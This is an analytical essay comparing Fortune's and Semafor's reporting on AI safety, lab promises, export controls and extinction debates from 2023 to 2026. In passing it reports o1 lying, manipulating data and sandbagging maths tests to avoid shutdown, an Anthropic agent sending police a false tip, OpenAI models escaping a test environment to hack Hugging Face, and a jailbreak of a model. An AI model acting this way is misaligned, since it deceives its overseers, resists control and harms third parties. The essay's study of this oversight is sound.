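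His other proposals are more conventional. He wants companies to disclose more about how they train their models, independent auditors to check them, and national and international agencies to oversee AI. He told Alation that Congress should set general principles and let an agency adjust the details as the technology changes. California's SB 1047 was aimed at disasters causing more than $500 million in damage. Kahn thought it was "a step in the right direction", though he would have preferred a federal law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

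Kahn would also ban companies from paying to have chatbots recommend their products or send readers to their websites. He told Masters of Scale that news publishers were already negotiating to be displayed more prominently in chatbots, and that this set a dangerous precedent. Fortune, his employer, joined the revenue-sharing programme of Perplexity, an AI search engine, the month his book came out. The programme gives Fortune a financial interest in which articles Perplexity cites, though it does not let publishers pay for prominence.

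Reviewers liked Kahn's judgment more than his solutions. Publishers Weekly's review of *Mastering AI* (2024) called the book shrewd, levelheaded and "one of the more convincing assessments" of how AI will change society, and found its roadmap helpful. Kirkus Reviews praised Kahn as a reliable and fair-minded guide, but thought the book's key weakness was the difficulty of devising and carrying out such finely balanced policies, a criticism that the trouble with the robot tax supports. The Kirkus reviewer said governments had handled earlier technologies poorly, and called the idea of a social consensus on limits "more hopeful than realistic".

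### Where extinction belongs on the list

Some people think Kahn is wrong to put lost writing skills first among the dangers of AI, because they believe AI could kill everyone. Soares, the co-author of the book Albergotti covered in 2025, told Mounk that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely result is that everybody dies. Some industry insiders are also worried. Amodei, one of Kahn's interviewees, signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI", according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025).

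"Remote" could mean that the danger is far off or that it is small. In his interview with Alation, Kahn said he did not expect AGI within five years, the period he had in mind for the book, because AI systems need far more examples than a person does to learn something. That is a reason to think the danger is far off, but not that it will be small once such systems exist. If controlling them takes many years of research, the work has to start early. AI has since advanced so quickly that his forecast now looks like it put AGI too far away.

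Lawfare's reviewer judged Soares's case unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Kahn can't answer these questions either, so he can't confidently call the risk remote.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests dividing the dangers differently. He thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, and so overlook the power AI will give people, including the power to make terrible weapons. Kahn mentions engineered diseases, and he writes that automating decisions about nuclear weapons could end the world. But he lists these dangers apart from superintelligence, and elsewhere he describes the added risk of bioterrorism as slight. Counting them as existential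 risks would move existential risk up his list.

The opposite complaint is that talk of extinction is a distraction. In May 2023 Kahn described critics who saw it as a cynical ploy by technologists to make their products sound powerful and to draw regulators away from bias, the use of people's data without consent, and badly paid contract labour. He partly shares this worry and insists that extinction must not crowd out other work, but he gives no example of that happening. Many of his remedies would address both present harms and the risk of extinction. For example, an auditor who tests a model for deception learns something about fraud today and about loss of control later.

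### Checking the labs' promises

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 people. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered Leike's resignation for Fortune on 17 May. Four days later Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share.

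Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

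Kahn gave readers more information for judging his report than Albergotti did in his scoop about Musk. He explained that his sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, since OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. He also reported that his sources disagreed about the shortage. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while one said it had existed from the start. Leike had already complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

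OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman had answered Leike on X, thanking him and promising rigorous testing, but the passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%.

The pledge was vague. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but dissolving the team made that defence much harder to use. Later reporting supports the central claim. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

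Kahn kept returning to the conflict between safety and speed. That October, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported complaints inside the company that the model had come out too early. In December, *Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe* (Kahn, 2024) examined the safety report OpenAI had published with the finished o1. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that the model would sometimes lie and manipulate data to reach a goal. In one test, it deliberately got mathematics questions wrong after learning that researchers would shut it down if it seemed too capable.

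Kahn was more troubled that, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI had kept improving o1 during the tests, so its report did not describe the version it released. An OpenAI employee replied on X that any significantly more capable version would go through the tests, but outsiders could not verify this. Kahn noted that a drug company needs official approval even to change the colour of a pill.

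The same issue covered the grades that seven outside experts had given the labs' safety practices. Anthropic did best with a C. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, the Chinese company Zhipu AI a D, Musk's xAI a D– and Meta an F. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent existential risks, had commissioned the panel, and Kahn quoted no response from the companies. He explained that Meta failed largely because it publishes its models' weights. The grade therefore partly reflects the panel's view of open release, the policy Kahn had challenged in July 2023, and readers who favour that policy would discount it.

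Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kahn the grades were low because none of the companies had much idea how to control increasingly powerful systems. If so, testing the final version of o1 would have made OpenAI's report more honest without showing that the model was safe. Tegmark planned to repeat the exercise every six months and hoped the labs would compete for better grades. He also complained that a sandwich shop had to meet more legal safety standards than an AI company.

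## How Fortune and Semafor reported AI safety and governance in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 much of the argument over AI safety moved to Washington, and Anthropic was usually central to it. Albergotti reported why officials were angry with the company, while Kahn mostly wrote columns about what the rules should be.

### The surveillance scoop

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic's restrictions on its Claude models had deepened hostility to the company inside the Trump administration. Contractors working with federal law enforcement wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of American citizens, and Anthropic refused to make an exception. The refusal affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In some cases the contractors had no good alternative, because Claude was the only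 top-tier model the government had cleared for top-secret work.

Albergotti's sources were two unnamed senior officials, both from the side with the complaint. They also said they worried that Anthropic enforced its policy selectively, based on its politics. Albergotti notes that the policy had long been in effect, which counts against that charge. Anthropic declined to comment, and the story has no "Room for Disagreement" section. The story also compares the policy with OpenAI's, which readers could check. OpenAI's policy forbids only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to leave room for lawful monitoring by the police.

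In "Reed's view", Albergotti argued that ordinary software does not come with such conditions. An agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils. The comparison is weak because, unlike Excel, a model that sifts intercepted conversations does part of the surveillance itself. Its maker therefore looks more like a contractor turning down a job than a seller of spreadsheets. Albergotti ended by predicting that Anthropic's politics could hurt its government business.

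According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain on 27 February 2026 and banned it from government contracts because it would not allow domestic surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. Both the administration's hostility and Anthropic's refusal were therefore real, although the final break was with the Pentagon and not with the police agencies in the scoop. The charge of political favouritism still depends on the word of two officials.

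### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding software flaws. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a version with guardrails against such use. Days later, on Friday 12 June, the US government put both models under export controls, which restrict who abroad, or which foreign nationals, may receive a technology. US law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company cut off every customer.

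Albergotti published *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) a little over seven hours after the order arrived. The story cites no anonymous sources and relies on Anthropic's blog post, in which the company disagreed with the decision. Under "The News", Albergotti also predicted that if the order was real policy and not revenge for the Pentagon dispute, frontier models would become unprofitable to develop and perhaps illegal. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, before the prediction could be tested.

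In his opinion section, he suspected that Anthropic was wrong about how dangerous Mythos was and that the government was overreacting, but he held Anthropic partly responsible because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take such dangers seriously. This blurs the difference between asking for general rules and asking for the government to act against one's own company. Amodei had asked for an agency with legal powers to license models, but he got a letter on a Friday evening.

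That Saturday evening, Albergotti (2026) reported in an exclusive, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. He cited one "person familiar with the matter" and did not indicate that person's interests. He acknowledged that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so, or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the controls. Both statements could be true, since the White House could have suspected Chinese access without telling the company.

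Other reporting confirms the controls but gives a different reason. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement. An official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's guardrails, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave much the same explanation on X, but he said the jailbroken model was Fable, whereas the official said it was Mythos. Neither mentioned China in these accounts. The jailbreak is therefore well supported as a motive, while the claim about Chinese access comes from a single unnamed person.

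Albergotti also reported, crediting The Information, that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the administration. Three days later, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that Amazon's $13 billion investment in Anthropic made its warning hard to interpret, and that Amazon still owed the public an explanation. He rejected the theory that Amazon was sabotaging a rival. He also reported that many security experts thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had left alone.

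### Kahn on what the rules should be

In that June column, Kahn mainly argued that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI but would not admit it. He quoted Dean Ball, who had briefly helped shape the administration's AI policy and now attacked it. Ball said the requirements were secret "even to the administration itself", which would discover them as it reacted to events. Some people found it ironic that Anthropic was complaining about regulation, but Kahn said he sympathised with the company's demand for a transparent process set out in law.

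After the government restored Mythos on 26 June and Fable four days later, Kahn (2026), *Fable and Mythos are back*, argued that officials were still making up the rules and that the harm would outlast the controls. Customers had learned that Washington could switch off a model they depended on. European companies wanted alternatives, and more American companies were talking about open-source models. The most capable of those are Chinese, which brings political and reputational risks. Kahn did report one possible improvement, voluntary cybersecurity standards that the government was working out with the labs.

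Clear rules would still require somebody to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. Kahn acknowledged this in June but proposed no threshold. He also observed that the logic behind the controls leads "perhaps inevitably" to nationalising frontier AI, because a more capable model will always be a more dangerous export. Transparency would not remove that problem, since a clear rule could still be very strict.

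The evidence for his claim of lasting damage is mixed. In August he cited a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing what losing access to American models would cost, which was the reaction he had predicted. But the same newsletter cited Bloomberg's figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue, up from $47 billion in May, so customers were not leaving, though they may have been looking for a fallback.

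That August issue was mainly about a quarrel that began on the podcast "All In". On the show, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and Sacks, a co-host, repeated his charge that Amodei was seeking regulatory capture, in which a company uses rules to shut out competitors. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic favoured rules that exempted smaller companies, and that the industry would have to win back the public's trust by delivering on its promises. Sacks then wrote that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead.

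Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, and that most people are glad drivers need licenses and cars need inspections. He added that China has some AI laws stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material closely. Kahn also used the sandwich-shop comparison that Tegmark had given him in 2024, this time crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

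These examples show that regulated industries can thrive, which refutes the idea that all regulation kills competition. They don't address Sacks's complaint about delay, because a restaurant that waits a month for an inspector isn't in a technological race. The nuclear example may even support Sacks's claim that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", since governments kept the most dangerous nuclear work largely in their own hands. Kahn had also spent June describing how the administration, which would be running the DMV, used its powers against a company it disliked.

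In October he wrote about strict liability, a remedy that makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless, as some places do with the owner of a tiger. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, attributes the idea's appeal to recent events. An Anthropic agent had filled in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the White House had ordered the labs to disclose such incidents. Kahn called this order the closest the administration had come to mandating anything, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in June that it already ran a mandatory licensing regime.

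He says strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Presumably, a lab liable for whatever a customer does with its model would rather do the work itself and keep the profit.

How much these objections matter depends on how broad the law is. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would apply strict liability only to developers of the most powerful systems, and only for catastrophic harm, which would spare most open-source projects. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they have no access to the evidence inside a lab, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms. Without a new law, victims would probably still have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)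 that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

The first drawback is the serious one, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, given how heavily society relies on the developers to find the risks. Ramakrishnan calls for government or neutral experts to check the companies' work beforehand, a system that again resembles the DMV.

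### Two views of extinction

Albergotti has been wary of AI panic since he began covering AI for Semafor. Albergotti (2023) wrote in a March newsletter that the jump in AI's abilities had created "a full-blown panic in every corner of society", while granting that there were things to be concerned about. When he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, he thought extinction very unlikely and complained that there was "really no way to disprove it".

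That is true of any forecast until its time is up, including the forecast that everything will be fine. But parts of the book's argument can be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people will not be able to contain a powerful model. Kahn reported that some of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test system in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One escape is far less serious than the end of the world, but it is evidence on whether people can contain such models.

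Albergotti thought the real problem was that nobody understands what happens inside these models. He wrote that this "may be more of a weakness than a danger", because companies could not trust such unpredictable software with anything very important and were better off using it for occasional features. That judgment soon looked dated, and by June 2026 Semafor's list of his stories included one arguing that AI had become so useful that companies had already lost control of it at work. Albergotti had allowed for this in the review, writing that the potential risks would look very different if breakthroughs came.

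He wrote about extinction again in September 2026, the week it became front-page news. OpenAI had published several blog posts expressing worry the weekend before. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views by Thursday, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned that "most people could die" and said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. On Friday, Altman told Fortune that he expected the labs to agree on a joint plan. On Saturday, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and promised outside evaluators permanent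 access to Anthropic. Trump resisted calls to slow down and attacked Anthropic.

Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that "blindly believing" people who say AI could kill us means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. The warning is easy to accept as worded, because few people would defend believing anything blindly. It is harder to say whether someone who believes Hubinger after weighing the evidence must also neglect the economy. The risks Albergotti names are close to the ones Kahn had put ahead of extinction in *Mastering AI*.

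In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, an issue published four days later, Kahn (2026) takes a very different tone and treats the week as a political opening. He writes that efforts to regulate AI had mostly stalled for years, but now "the air is electric with possibility". He turns to Altman and Amodei for answers about what happens next. To explain why Coxon succeeded where more famous people had failed, he summarises *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In Lichtenberg's account, news of rogue AI and people's own experience with AI agents had made loss of control easier to imagine, and the approaching stock-market listings probably helped.

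In a July 2025 issue of Eye on AI, one of Kahn's colleagues predicted that researchers worried about existential risk would regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

Kahn calls Coxon a safety researcher, but Coxon's post says he worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. The mistake matters because a warning from someone who built the models is harder to dismiss as a safety specialist's preoccupation.

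Neither man speaks for his whole outlet. The day before Albergotti's column, Semafor's Flagship newsletter ran *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), which reported Christiano's fears without questioning them. A week later, Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, compared the debate to old newspaper arguments about nuclear power but noted the analogy's limits. At Fortune, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about the risk.

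### Safety as a business story

Fortune's biggest contribution that week was an on-camera interview with Altman by its editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, which Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Altman said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without getting better at understanding and monitoring its models. Oreskovic added that Altman had left open whether a pact would mean a halt or a slowdown and who would check that the companies kept to it, and that antitrust law might forbid a pact without the government's consent.

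Altman also said in the interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. He said he would have no trouble telling investors that safety had cost them money, since OpenAI had warned them when they invested that this could happen. This is useful to know about OpenAI's governance, because a promise to slow down means little if shareholders can punish the company for doing so.

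Two days later, the magazine's leadership newsletter treated the same events as a management problem. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (trying to change it from inside), and Coxon chose exit. Umoh thinks that the longer people stay, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or trying to excuse themselves afterwards. She writes that the chief executives have to decide whether to slow down, and that Amodei's proposed limits depend on his competitors agreeing to them.

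Kahn also wrote this way in late June, when he examined whether Anthropic might have avoided the export controls with a better political strategy. Kahn (2026), *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, attributes the clashes in its headline to "a decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington". Two weeks earlier he had called the government's treatment of the company arbitrary and capricious. The two views are compatible, but the later article presents the crisis as a chief executive's mistake rather than an abuse of power.

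The table sorts some of these pieces by frame. It is a reading of a small sample, not a measurement of either outlet's coverage.

| Piece | Problem | Cause | Parties with a stake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, September 2025 | Agencies cannot use AI as they wish | Anthropic's policy and politics | Officials, contractors, Anthropic | None offered |
| Albergotti, June 2026 | An order that could cripple the labs | Government overreaction, encouraged by Anthropic | Labs, their foreign staff, the US in its race with China | None offered |
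| Kahn, July 2026 | Nobody can predict what the government will allow | Officials improvising | Labs, customers, security teams | Clear public rules |
| Kahn, August 2026 | A false choice between safety and competition | Hostility to all regulation | The public, large and small companies | Safety rules like those for food and cars |
| Oreskovic, September 2026 | AI is outrunning its safeguards | Competition between labs | Labs, their rivals, the public | A pact between companies |
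| Umoh, September 2026 | Leaders fear the race they are running | Commercial and geopolitical rivalry | Executives and employees | A decision to act differently |

Kahn's pieces offer remedies and Albergotti's two do not, partly because Kahn was writing a column and Albergotti was breaking news. Their choice of whose views to include is more revealing. Albergotti's surveillance story quotes officials and describes contractors' troubles, but nobody in it speaks for the people under surveillance. Companies and officials dominate the other pieces too, as one might expect from outlets that sell advertising and conference seats to executives. Safety is also a small part of Albergotti's work. Of 18 of his stories that Semafor lists up to June 2026, most concern products, costs and deals, and only a couple deal directly with federal oversight of AI.

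### Are reporters amplifying a sales pitch?

Many critics thought the press had been fooled. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote in The Intercept that talk of apocalypse leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get incredibly rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, described extinction as a story that the industry had imposed. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the previous ten days of conversation as "absurd and irresponsible". Fortune also published a version of the charge in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in which Messer (2026) told readers that everyone selling them that story "is selling you something".

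Newton gives the best reply. He grants that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them, but he thinks their warnings deserve attention anyway. A self-interested person can still be right. Newton has an interest of his own, since his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he discloses at the top of the column.

The marketing theory also does not explain some of the events well. Coxon gave up his job and insisted, in a passage that PBS News Hour read out, that "this is not a marketing stunt". OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If Albergotti is right that Anthropic's warnings helped bring about the export controls, they cost the company two weeks of sales of its best public model. People who suspect Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" said in June that it was reaping what it had sowed, but by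 then the supposed marketing had backfired.

Lennard's complaint still holds, because a sincere warning can crowd out other subjects as easily as a cynical one. A narrower worry about access also remains, because a chief executive who gives a magazine an exclusive interview chooses when to give it and talks mostly about the future. Shontell could get Altman's promise to put safety above profit on the record, but she could not test it that day. Kahn did test such a promise in his 2024 report on the computing power that OpenAI's safety team never received, and he needed half a dozen sources who feared for their jobs to do it.
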